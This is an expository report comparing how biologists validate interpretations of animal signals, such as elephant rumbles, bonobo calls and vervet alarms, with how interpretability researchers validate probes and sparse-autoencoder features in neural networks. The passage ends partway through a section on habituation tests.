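# How decoders of animal signals are validated, and what neural network interpretability can take from it

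## Two fields that decode signals without a dictionary

Biologists who study animal communication try to work out what calls, gestures and other signals mean to the animals that use them. Computer scientists who work on neural network interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Neither group can look up the answer, because animals cannot confirm a translation and engineers did not assign meanings to a network's internal states, which arise through automatic training. Both groups therefore need indirect ways to check a proposed meaning. Biologists have spent decades developing such checks and finding out how they fail.

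Vervet monkeys in Africa have an alarm call that, on the usual account, means "eagle". A researcher might similarly claim that a neuron in a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text) stands for "blue". Both claims look like dictionary entries, but what would make them true?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes what to expect of a neuron that represents "blue". Its value should be large whenever the model is processing the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering that value should shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Similarly, if a monkey call means "eagle", monkeys should give it when an eagle is nearby and not otherwise, and hearing it should make listeners behave as if an eagle were there even when none is. These are separate facts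 about the call, and neither establishes what it is for.

### The basic vocabulary

Biologists commonly use *signal* to mean something an animal does or displays that changes the behaviour of other animals, and that evolution has preserved because of that effect. When a deer barks at the sight of a wolf and other deer bolt, the bark is a signal, the barking deer is the *sender*, and the deer that bolt are *receivers*. A mouse rustling in dry leaves also changes an owl's behaviour, but the rustle is not a signal because mice don't benefit from the owl's response. A *call type* is a class of vocalizations that researchers group together by sound, context or both, such as all the recordings labelled "eagle call". The animals may sort the same sounds differently.

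A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece. When the model reads "the sky is blue", the word "blue" has one list at the tenth layer and another at the eleventh. A neuron supplies one number in such a list.

Researchers have found many neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, so they also look for directions. A direction assigns a weight to every number in the list, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the direction is present at that word. A *feature* is a neuron or direction that is supposed to stand for some property. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector in an image model, which responds to pictures containing a curve.

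A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the method. Researchers run a trained model on labelled inputs, record its activations, and train a separate model to predict the labels from them. For example, the inputs could be sentences with singular and plural subjects. If the probe correctly predicts whether the subject is singular or plural in new sentences, the activations contain that information. The probe's score also depends on the kind of classifier and the sentences chosen, so it never measures the network alone.

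Probes need labels in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* does without them. It takes a list of activations h and computes a longer list z = E(h), in which most entries are zero. From z it then rebuilds an approximation D(z) of the original. In the standard version, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large body of text:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z corresponds to one learned direction, so the activations for "blue" in "the sky is blue" might be represented as the sum of one direction that is active on colour words and another that is active in text about weather. Researchers call the learned set of directions a dictionary, but it contains no definitions, so a person or another language model still has to read the passages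 in which a direction is most active and write a label for it.

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders only to observe a network. In an *intervention*, they change an activation while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. For example, a researcher could set the supposed "blue" neuron to zero while the model completes "The colour of a clear sky is", and compare the probability of "blue" before and after. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide interpretability methods into those that observe the network passively and those that alter it. Field biologists make the same distinction between recording what animals do and playing sounds to them.

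This report uses *decoder* for any procedure, human or machine, that assigns a meaning or function to a signal or an internal state. The term covers probes as well as biologists working with binoculars and a notebook.

### Three things "ground truth" can mean

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to brain activity. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes how a Harvard group used a version of them to split the activity of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of an event and another for its salience. Ba notes that a human usually has to label such components, and asks whether they are the ground-truth ones. Ground truth is an independent fact against which a decoding can be scored, and the relevant fact depends on what one wants to know.

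A signal's meaning may be *what goes with the signal*. The call would then mean whatever tends to be present when monkeys give it, and the neuron would mean whatever property of the text goes with its high values. In *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) treat this as the most permissive notion of representation in use, on which an internal state represents anything it reliably carries information about. But a state carries information about many things. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. On this notion, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

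Defining a signal's meaning by what accompanies it also leaves no room for mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for a cup on the right. The person's visual system seems to have the location wrong, yet its states carry exactly as much information about the cup as anyone else's. Similarly, if monkeys also give the eagle call when vultures pass, the call accompanies any "large bird overhead", so calling at a vulture doesn't count as a mistake.

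Ground truth may instead be what the receiver does with the signal. Listening monkeys look up or run for cover. In a network, the later layers compute something from the activation, which may or may not affect the output. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can contain information relevant to the system's goals, in an easily readable format, and still play no part in its behaviour. A probe would score well on such a state even though the network does not rely on it. Some philosophers have wanted to define content by the role a state plays in the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's view that content "is and must be a function of its function in the system". But the receiver's response can also leave the meaning unclear, since a dash into the bushes fits "eagle", "danger from above" and "get into the bushes" about equally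 well.

The remaining candidate is what the signal is for. In animals, this is the effect that made the signal useful enough to persist over generations. If the call exists because it saved monkeys from eagles, then a call at a vulture is a false alarm. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a region of the human brain that responds to faces, supposing for the sake of argument that it responds in the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces. If the region represents whatever accompanies its response, it represents "face or face-like thing" and is never wrong. But if its function is to identify other people, responding to a socket is an error.

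A signal's function can even differ from what usually accompanies it. Baker and colleagues note that an animal may do better with a representation of predators that errs towards false positives, because fleeing from nothing does much less harm than failing to flee from a predator. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that missing an eagle is a hundred times as harmful as a needless dash for cover. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above roughly one per cent, and a monkey that followed this rule might be wrong most of the time. The call's function would still be to warn of eagles, but a decoder that only counted what was overhead would have trouble detecting that.

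The nearest equivalent to a signal's function in a neural network is the network's task. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they can misrepresent it. One of Harding's toy cases shows why the third criterion is needed. The language model BERT, tuned to judge grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation may be false, but it only makes sense if an activation can misrepresent a word.

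*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three criteria and holds that anything that can represent must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for whether a state represents should not require the possibility of error. It also argues that building the task into the criteria makes the resulting claims less general. Validating a decoding does not require settling what "representation" means, but it does require a way to tell a wrong label from a network error. When a "blue" neuron is active on the word "green", either could be the cause, and we cannot tell which without some idea of what the neuron is for.

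Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Like much of the interpretability literature, this definition covers what the feature correlates with and what the network does with it, but not what it is for.

### Sender and receiver inside one network

Harding's set-up also connects the two fields. If we cut a network at an intermediate layer, the part before the cut turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the part after it turns h(s) into an output. We can then treat the earlier part as the sender, the activation as the signal and the later part as the receiver. Playing a recorded call to a troop of monkeys corresponds to writing a recorded activation into a running model and observing its effect on the later layers.

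The analogy between animal calls and network activations is loose in several places. A call leaves one body and enters another, so nobody has to decide where the signal is, but in a network the researcher has to choose, and can choose any layer. In a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activation at a given layer contains the original input plus everything the earlier layers have contributed. This makes it more like a snapshot of a monkey's whole brain than a call. Biologists also have to consider that a monkey may gain by misleading its neighbours, whereas the parts of a network before and after the chosen layer are normally trained together on a single measure of success.

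The biggest difference is that network researchers have far better access to what they study. They can copy a network, run it twice on the same input with the random choices held fixed, change one number in the second run, and attribute the whole difference in output to that change. They can repeat this a million times, starting from the same state each time. A monkey that hears an eagle call from a loudspeaker and finds no eagle is slightly changed by the experience. Network researchers can also read every activation in an open network, while biologists hear only the call.

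Access to all the parts of a system is not enough to know what any of them means. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which argues that interpretability should borrow methods from the study of brains and behaviour, recalls the case of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists mapped all of its neurons and connections, but the map alone did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

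An animal's environment narrows what its calls could mean. Eagles kill monkeys, and a field worker can see eagles without having a theory about calls. These facts make "eagle" a better candidate than "brown object at forty degrees above the horizon", even where the two go together. A language model's environment is mostly text. The model also has a training objective, which engineers wrote down exactly, and Harding observes that this makes an artificial system's task easier to state than an animal's. But the objective applies to the network as a whole. "Predict the next word" does not settle what a single direction at the tenth layer is for, and current models are trained further on other objectives, so it is not obvious which objective should count.

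### Calls for better validation

Researchers in both fields have said that their methods for checking decoders lag behind the decoders themselves. In 2023 a group of biologists and machine-learning researchers from several universities, the Earth Species Project (which applies machine learning to animal communication) and Project CETI (which studies sperm whales) listed model validation among the challenges facing the new methods. They expected machine learning to be good at finding associations between sounds and behaviour, which would suggest hypotheses that controlled experiments would then have to test. They thought large archives of recordings would probably not be enough to work out what the sounds are for, because archives seldom record who was calling, who was listening and what was happening. The group recommended developing the methods on captive rodents, bats and birds, where experiments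 are comparatively easy, before moving on to wild animals that are hard to observe.

A more basic complaint about interpretability is that it has no agreed way to measure whether a decoding is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the network actually does. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found no accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness or usefulness. A year later Barez and colleagues still reported no standardised evaluation, and added that papers often show hand-picked examples, omit simple baselines and favour explanations for being persuasive. They propose their own measures but leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three standards. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets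 a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

Adopting one of the existing measures would not settle the matter, because they can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that pick out the parts of an input responsible for an output. Two common measures are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the chosen words remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the chosen words are deleted, so a large drop is good.

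In an invented example of how they conflict, a model gives a review a baseline 0.50 probability of being positive. Having "excellent", "superb" or both adds 0.30, and "cheap" adds 0.15. A review with all three words gets a probability of 0.95.

| Explanation offered | Score with only that word | Drop (sufficiency) | Score without that word | Drop (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0 |
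| "cheap" | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

"Excellent" is the better explanation by sufficiency and "cheap" is the better one by comprehensiveness, even though everything about the model is known. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone who picks a measure has to justify it by how they intend to use the explanation.

Their analysis does not cover features inside a network, but the same problem can arise there. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run through several redundant pathways. Deleting a "blue" feature might then change nothing, because another feature has the same effect, even though amplifying the first fills the output with blue things.

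## Correlation with context: what accompanies the signal

The easiest evidence to collect about a signal is a record of what was happening each time an animal gave it. Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz (2025), in *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, describe a proposal to define a call's meaning as the circumstances that accompany it more often than chance would predict. Researchers can apply this definition without disturbing the animals, and it covers calls that are hard to test with a loudspeaker. For example, if a call means "stay put", a resting animal that hears it will keep resting, so playing the call produces no visible change.

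"More often than chance" requires a comparison. Suppose bonobos are feeding during 60 per cent of their whistles. That suggests a link with food only if they are feeding during a much smaller share of their other calls.

### From recordings to an accuracy score

Researchers first record animals and cut the recordings into units. Silences make this easy in many species, but some crows and their relatives call in long runs with few pauses and produce many sounds that fall between call types. For each call, an observer notes who called, who was nearby, and what happened before and after. The researchers then take acoustic measurements of each call, such as the energy in different frequency bands, and train a classifier to predict the context from them.

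A classifier can memorise the calls it trained on, so only its accuracy on held-out calls counts. In sevenfold cross-validation, researchers divide the calls into seven groups, train on six and test on the seventh, and repeat until every group has been tested. To estimate chance accuracy, they shuffle the data so that sounds are no longer matched to their contexts, then repeat the whole procedure, often thousands of times.

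### Do elephants have names?

Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, used this procedure on wild elephants in Kenya. They analysed 469 rumbles, which are low-frequency calls, from 101 callers to 117 receivers. The rumbles were of three kinds: contact calls to a family member out of sight, greetings, and calls that females give while caring for calves. The context they wanted to predict was the receiver. For a contact call, they took the receiver to be the only adult family member away from the caller, or the only elephant who responded.

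The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. On the 437 calls with a known caller, it picked the right receiver 27.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing among 117 elephants, which would be right less than 1 per cent of the time, is too low a baseline because some elephants received more calls than others. One received 40 of the 469 calls, so always naming that elephant would be right about 8.5 per cent of the time. Running the classifier on shuffled acoustic measurements gives a baseline that accounts for this imbalance. Over 10,000 such runs, the average score was 8.0 per cent, and no run reached 27.5.

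Something in the recordings therefore correlates with the receiver, but it need not be a name. Elephants have distinctive voices, and at least half of the receivers in the data had only one caller, so a classifier that identified the caller could often predict the receiver from that alone. Pardo and colleagues also noticed that calls from the same date resembled each other more than calls from different dates.

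### How a voice can pass for a meaning

In an invented example, four monkeys give 50 calls each, some at eagles and some at food. The calls differ only in the monkeys' voices, so each monkey sounds the same whether it is calling at an eagle or at food.

| Monkey | Calls at eagles | Calls at food |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 |
| B | 45 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 45 |
| D | 5 | 45 |

Suppose researchers split the data by call, training on half of each monkey's calls and testing on the other half. The classifier learns to tell the four monkeys apart by voice and predicts each one's usual context. It gets 90 per cent of the test calls right, compared with 50 per cent on shuffled data.

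Now suppose they split the calls by individual, training on A and C and testing on B and D. The classifier has learned to associate A's voice with eagles and C's with food. It gets 45 of B's 50 calls right if B sounds more like A, and 5 right if B sounds more like C. If both are equally likely, it averages 25 out of 50. The same is true for D, so the expected accuracy is 50 per cent, which is chance.

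Even this split can mislead when there are few animals. One time in four, B will sound like A and D like C, and the score will be 90 per cent again.

Recording sessions can also mislead a classifier. If most of the alarm calls for eagles come from one windy morning, the classifier can learn to detect wind, and the remedy is to hold out whole sessions. Arousal is harder to control for. Many frightened animals might call louder and higher regardless of what frightened them, and a classifier that detected only fear would still separate "eagle" from "food" on new animals and new days, so holding out data does not help. Researchers need to compare contexts that are about equally alarming, such as eagles and leopards.

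### What the elephant result can support

For their main result, Pardo and colleagues spread the calls from each pair of caller and receiver across the seven groups, so the classifier was trained and tested on calls from the same pairs. In a stricter version, they kept each pair's calls together, so the classifier had to recognise a receiver from calls by other elephants. It scored 1.1 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for shuffled data.

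The classifier could not learn to identify some receivers in the stricter test, because a receiver with only one caller was absent from the training data when calls to it were tested. In Neme's *Elephants may call each other by name, a rare trait in nature* (2024), the zoologist Yossi Yovel similarly argues that nobody can learn a receiver's name from a single caller unless callers share it. He also considers fewer than 500 calls very little data for such a study. Pardo replies that elephants may use something like nicknames, as people do with Liz and Ellie, which would overlap too little for the classifier to detect.

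Comparing one elephant's calls to different receivers would still detect private nicknames. Pardo and colleagues found that two calls from the same caller were more alike if they also had the same receiver, even after allowing for the date, the behavioural context and the type of relationship, such as mother and calf. This is better evidence than the 27.5 per cent figure, which includes no correction for date.

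The similarity score may be biased, because it came from a random forest trained to identify the receivers of these same calls. The score counted how often two calls ended up in the same final branch of a tree. If a tree keeps splitting until each branch contains only one receiver's calls, two training calls can share a branch only if they share a receiver, so the training may have inflated the similarity between calls to the same elephant. The same score also suggested that different callers sound slightly alike when addressing the same elephant, which the held-out classifier could not confirm. Either weakly shared names or a biased score would produce that pattern. Training on some days and testing on others, separately for each caller, would be a cleaner test.

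Yovel's more basic objection is that signals can differ consistently between receivers without containing names. If someone always says "hi" to one friend and "hey" to another, a classifier will treat the greetings as the friends' names.

Besides using a classifier, Pardo and colleagues played calls through a loudspeaker to 17 elephants. Most heard one call originally addressed to them and one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant, at least a week apart. After calls addressed to them, the elephants approached the speaker sooner, answered sooner, and produced about 2.4 times as many calls. Two measures of vigilance showed no clear difference, and one elephant responded more strongly to the call that wasn't addressed to it.

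Elephants seem to detect something in a call that depends on its addressee, which makes it much harder to argue that the classifier had merely found the caller's voice or the wind on the day of recording. It could be a name, or a tone that the caller uses with that companion. Pardo and colleagues adjusted for the type of relationship, but this doesn't rule out tone, because two sisters can have very different relationships with the same aunt. Robert Barton, an evolutionary biologist at Durham University, thinks the data do not justify calling the sounds labels or names at all, since animals could learn by simple association which sounds go with which individuals.

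Part of this disagreement is about the word "name". In Live Science's *Do other animals call each other by name?*, the cognitive psychologist Kelly Jaakkola describes three minimum criteria that she and her colleagues proposed in July 2026. The call must pick out one individual, it must stand for that individual in the mind of the animal using it, and at least two animals must share it. Jaakkola thinks dolphins come closest to meeting these criteria, and that more evidence is needed that elephants meet the second. A similar argument over marmosets is about how researchers train the classifier. *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates*, a reply to Jaakkola's criticism of an earlier study, reports that classifiers trained on single callers identify the receiver, and that those trained across callers find labels specific to each family.

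### Inferring how bonobos combine calls

The elephant study predicted one fact about each call. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, tried to infer what calls mean in general, and whether bonobos combine those meanings. A combination is trivial if its meaning is the sum of its parts, and nontrivial if one part modifies the other. The New York Times (2025) gives the nontrivial example of a "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who also dances.

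Mélissa Berthet followed wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and filled out a 336-item checklist for every call, which included whether the caller was grooming, whether a tree had just fallen, and what the others did next. Her team used multiple correspondence analysis, which places calls on a map so that those with similar checklists lie close together. They took the average position of all the peeps as the "meaning" of a peep. They tested a combination of two calls by comparing its position with the positions of its parts.

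According to Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, four call combinations passed the test for compositionality, three of them nontrivially. A high hoot usually draws the attention of distant bonobos, and a low hoot accompanies excitement. Berthet suggests translating the two together as "Pay attention to me because I am in distress".

Klaus Zuberbuehler, a psychologist at the University of St Andrews, praised the study but said it provides direct information only about the context in which bonobos produce calls, not about what the calls mean. He added that somebody will eventually have to ask the bonobos. Thierry Chaminade, a neuroscientist in Marseille, was concerned that the checklist reflects a human view of what matters, and noted that it leaves out the animals' emotions. Because of that omission, arousal remains a plausible alternative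 explanation, particularly for the hoots.

Other critics accepted the map but questioned how the team interpreted it. The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld told Scientific American that the combinations might be idioms like "break a leg", whose meaning does not come from the parts. The team replied that, by their calculations, the combinations remain related to their parts. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, explains that this reply is not enough because a fixed expression can easily grow out of calls that animals often gave together, and its meaning would then resemble theirs without any rule for combining them. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" understands "bad mopper" on first hearing, which is good evidence of a rule. Klinedinst notes that Berthet and colleagues identified no rule that holds across their four combinations.

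Steinert-Threlkeld told The New York Times that researchers could address this by training a computer on the meanings of single calls and testing whether it predicts the meanings of pairs it has never encountered. This applies the held-out test to whole combinations of calls.

The most damaging criticism is statistical. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data, 735 observations of 30 bonobos, with only 5 to 18 observations for each of the 19 combinations. They replaced every checklist answer with a coin flip, which removed any real relationship, and ran the relevant part of the original analysis 10,000 times. They still found at least one significant relationship in 34.5 per cent of runs. When they kept the original checklists' gaps and randomised only the remaining answers, the figure rose to 84.3 per cent.

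Multiple comparisons explain some of this. Wartel and colleagues counted a run as positive if any of its follow-up comparisons was significant at the 5 per cent level, and eight independent comparisons would produce a false positive in about 34 per cent of runs. That does not explain the jump to 84.3 per cent, which suggests that the pattern of missing answers itself creates structure on the map.

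They also proposed a replacement test. It measures what share of the total spread on the map lies between call types rather than within them:

R = (spread between call types) / (total spread)

They gave every call type equal weight, then shuffled the call-type labels and rebuilt the map each time. The real data gave R = 0.121, and about 26 per cent of the shuffled datasets did at least as well. By this measure, the map does not separate the calls better than chance, and the proposed dictionary of single calls is as doubtful as the combinations.

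I would not conclude that bonobo calls are unrelated to context. The test pools all 26 call types and all 336 items, many of which may be irrelevant, and it gives a combination with five observations as much weight as a common call. It could easily miss a real difference between two or three calls. But anyone who claims a relationship has to show it, and an analysis that so often finds structure in coin flips is not enough to do that.

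### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a context classifier that takes activations instead of sounds, and it can go wrong in the same way. If "keys" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a probe that classifies subjects as singular or plural can learn that the activations for "keys" go with "plural". It would score well even if the network had only stored which word was in the input. Splitting the data by noun, so that the test nouns are all new, is like splitting monkey calls by individual.

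John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured this kind of memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They wanted to know whether activations encode parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For comparison, they invented a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it fixed, so that "dog" might always get tag 7. Nothing about grammar helps with this task. A probe can solve it only by learning which word goes with which tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as

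selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71 per cent and the neural network about 93. Hewitt and Liang thus showed that the neural network could memorise almost any labelling, which the part-of-speech scores had not revealed.

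Biologists could use the same idea. In the invented monkey data, suppose A and C are labelled "heads" and B and D "tails". With the data split by call, the classifier recognises each voice and scores 100 per cent on this meaningless task, compared with 90 per cent on eagles and food. Its selectivity is therefore minus 10 points, which would alert biologists to the problem.

High selectivity still leaves open where the information came from, which is why researchers also run probes on untrained networks.

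### Labels written from the strongest examples

Labelling a feature from the passages that activate it most resembles writing down what was happening during an animal's loudest calls.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the sentences that most strongly activated individual BERT neurons across several text datasets in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one dataset, but could share a quite different theme in another. Each dataset contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so a neuron's top sentences can look consistent even when it encodes something more complicated. A field worker who recorded animal calls at a single waterhole would face the same risk.

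Researchers can test a neuron's label by using it to predict the neuron's activations. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then predict each neuron's activations from its label alone. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, where 1 means the predicted activations perfectly matched the real ones.

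More recent work uses simpler tests on the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a feature's label and a mixture of passages, and asked it to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Labels written only from the strongest activating examples tended to be too narrow and to fail on passages that activate the feature more weakly. Showing the labelling model examples from the whole range of activation strengths produced labels that did better on the test.

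The mix of passages in a test affects how much a label's score means. Suppose a label correctly picks out 90 per cent of the passages that activate a feature and wrongly picks out 5 per cent of the others. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, it gets 185 out of 200 right, or 92.5 per cent. But suppose only one passage in a thousand of ordinary text activates the feature. In 100,000 passages, the label picks out 90 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 of the rest, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picks out activate the feature. These numbers are invented, but sparse autoencoder features are designed to be active rarely, so a score on a balanced test gives little idea of how well a label would do on ordinary text.

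### Information that the receiver may not use

If a classifier beats a proper chance level on new individuals, sessions or words, the signal contains information about its context. This result rules out many proposed meanings, but even without confounds, it does not show that the receiver uses the information.

*Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups* reports that rumbles differ detectably between social groups, but classifiers trained on the rumbles identified the group with low accuracy. The differences probably do little to help elephants recognise each other, and may be a by-product of vocal learning that evolved for another purpose. Meerkat groups also have distinctive calls, yet meerkats do not seem to tell them apart.

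Neural networks show the same gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether sentences written to fit a feature's label activated the feature, and whether amplifying the feature changed the model's output as the label suggested. Labels based on activating passages often failed the second test. Labels based on the feature's effect on the output did better on that test, and combining the two sources worked best on both.

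## Playback: presenting the signal and watching the receiver

Even if monkeys give a certain call when eagles are near, other monkeys may not learn from it that an eagle is there. To test whether they do, researchers can run a *playback experiment*, in which they hide a loudspeaker, broadcast a recorded or synthetic call when no eagle is present, and film what the animals do. This removes the eagle and the other cues that usually accompany the call, such as the sight of the caller fleeing. If listeners still behave as they would towards an eagle, the sound alone is enough to produce that behaviour.

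Hopp and Morton, in *Sound Playback Studies*, trace the method to R. L. Garner, who in the early 1890s played a recording of a rhesus monkey's voice to her absent mate. He searched for her, found the horn of the playback machine, and put his arm into it up to the shoulder. He seemed to recognise the voice, but he was also responding to a strange object that squeaked.

Modern researchers try to make playbacks believable to the animals. Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Bioacoustic Field Research*, advise them to wait until the animal whose voice they will play is out of sight, and to put the speaker somewhere that animal could plausibly be. Whoever scores the film should watch it with the sound off, without knowing which call the monkeys heard. Some trials should follow the same procedure without playing a sound, in case the monkeys are reacting to people with equipment.

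### The vervet experiment

In 1967 Thomas Struhsaker reported that vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya, give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. Listeners also responded differently to each call, but a monkey that runs up a tree during a leopard alarm may have seen the leopard. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler therefore recorded the alarms and played them when no predator was around (*Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, 1980). Leopard alarms made the monkeys run into trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down. Isbell and Bidner (2016) add that vervets on the ground often stood on two legs to search for the snake.

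The team used both long and short versions of the calls and controlled their loudness, in case the monkeys were only responding to differences in length or loudness. *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys* (Ducheminsky, 2013) reports that the different responses remained when loudness was controlled for.

The vervet calls became the standard example of *functional reference*. A signal is functionally referential if animals produce it when a specific class of events occurs, and it evokes a fitting response even when no such event has occurred. Biologists adopted the word "functional" to avoid claiming that calls are like human words or that the caller intends to inform anyone. They still disagree about whether the concept is useful.

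Playing an alarm call tests only the second criterion. For the first, Seyfarth and Cheney (2003), in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, borrow a measure from research on conditioning. How much a call tells listeners about eagles depends on the difference

P(eagle | call) − P(eagle | no call)

If monkeys called equally often with and without eagles, the difference would be zero. Adult vervets at Amboseli gave eagle alarms almost only to raptors, but infants gave them to many kinds of birds, including pigeons. Fischer (2020) warns in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* that researchers can also overestimate how specific a call is by comparing only a few contexts. For instance, male vervets also give "leopard" alarms during encounters with rival groups.

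Even a call that perfectly matched the appearance of eagles could mean "above" or "close", because eagles tend to attack suddenly and from above. Cockerels shown a video of a raccoon flying overhead give their alarm for aerial predators, so they seem to be responding to where the threat is.

Klaus Zuberbühler, who later questioned whether the bonobo study had found meanings, separated these possibilities in wild Diana monkeys in Ivory Coast. In *Referential labelling in Diana monkeys* (2000), he played leopard growls or eagle shrieks to 23 groups and recorded their alarm calls. The speaker was about 25 or 75 metres away, and either near the ground or 20 to 35 metres up in the canopy. The monkeys' calls consistently depended on the type of predator, whatever its distance or height. The calls may also have contained some information about distance.

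### Information, arousal or an instruction?

Michael Owren and Drew Rendall proposed that alarm calls work by arousing listeners. Vervet alarms are loud, harsh and abrupt, which makes them hard to ignore. Listeners could learn, by conditioning, what tends to follow each call, and on this view saying that the calls carry information adds nothing to the explanation.

Seyfarth and Cheney accept that the calls are arousing, but think arousal cannot explain why each predator has its own call. They also point out that vervets respond to the same eagle alarm differently depending on where they are. On the ground, they look up or run into a bush. In a tree, they look up or come down and run into a bush. If they are already in a bush, they usually do nothing. They argue that the simplest explanation is that listeners learn from the call that an eagle is near and do whatever is sensible from where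 they are.

But the instruction "get into a bush" explains most of this too. Monkeys following it would leave trees and open ground, and those already in bushes would stay put. It doesn't explain looking up, though "check the sky or get into a bush" does. Playing single calls cannot rule out this kind of explanation, because a longer instruction can always cover another response.

Baboon grunts are harder to explain as general arousal. A dominant female baboon sometimes grunts to a female she has just attacked. Seyfarth and Cheney played victims their attacker's grunt, the grunt of an uninvolved dominant female, or nothing. After hearing the attacker's grunt, victims were more likely to approach her and to tolerate her approach. If any grunt calmed whoever heard it, the other female's grunt should have had the same effect.

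### A different result in South Africa

Nicholas Ducheminsky played alarm calls to two groups of vervets in South Africa, both larger and more spread out than the groups at Amboseli. In 62 trials he recorded 154 first responses. In 94 of them the monkey looked at the speaker, and in 20 it did nothing he could detect. Only 40 monkeys took evasive action, and 18 of those took the wrong action for the predator. None searched the sky or the ground as the call type would predict.

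The loudspeaker probably did not cause this result, because monkeys responded similarly to natural alarms. Of their 136 first responses to natural alarms, 17 were appropriate escapes and 15 were inappropriate ones. Distance may explain part of the difference from Amboseli. The South African monkeys were on average 32 metres from the speaker, compared with about 15 metres in the original experiment, and monkeys closer to a call were more likely to flee.

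About three-quarters of first responses to the played alarms included a startle, a sudden jerk of the body. Monkeys that looked towards the loudspeaker after control sounds, such as bird calls and human shouts, never startled. This fits Owren and Rendall's view that alarm calls act directly on the nervous system. The calls could also be informative, since a monkey 30 metres away might reasonably check on the caller before running. But in these groups the calls did not meet the second criterion of functional reference, because an alarm alone did not usually evoke the fitting response. A decoding that holds at 15 metres in small groups may therefore not hold for the whole species.

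### Separating meaning from sound

In an experiment published in 1988, Cheney and Seyfarth tested whether vervets compare calls by sound or by meaning. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) illustrates the difference with the word "treachery", which sounds like "lechery" but is closer in meaning to "deceit". The experiment used a *habituation test*, a method that psychologists developed for human infants.

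Researchers first measure how strongly an animal normally responds to calls A and B. They then play A repeatedly, with nothing following it, until the animal stops responding, and finally play B. The animal has treated the two calls as alike if its response to B is also weak, and as different if that response is as strong as usual.

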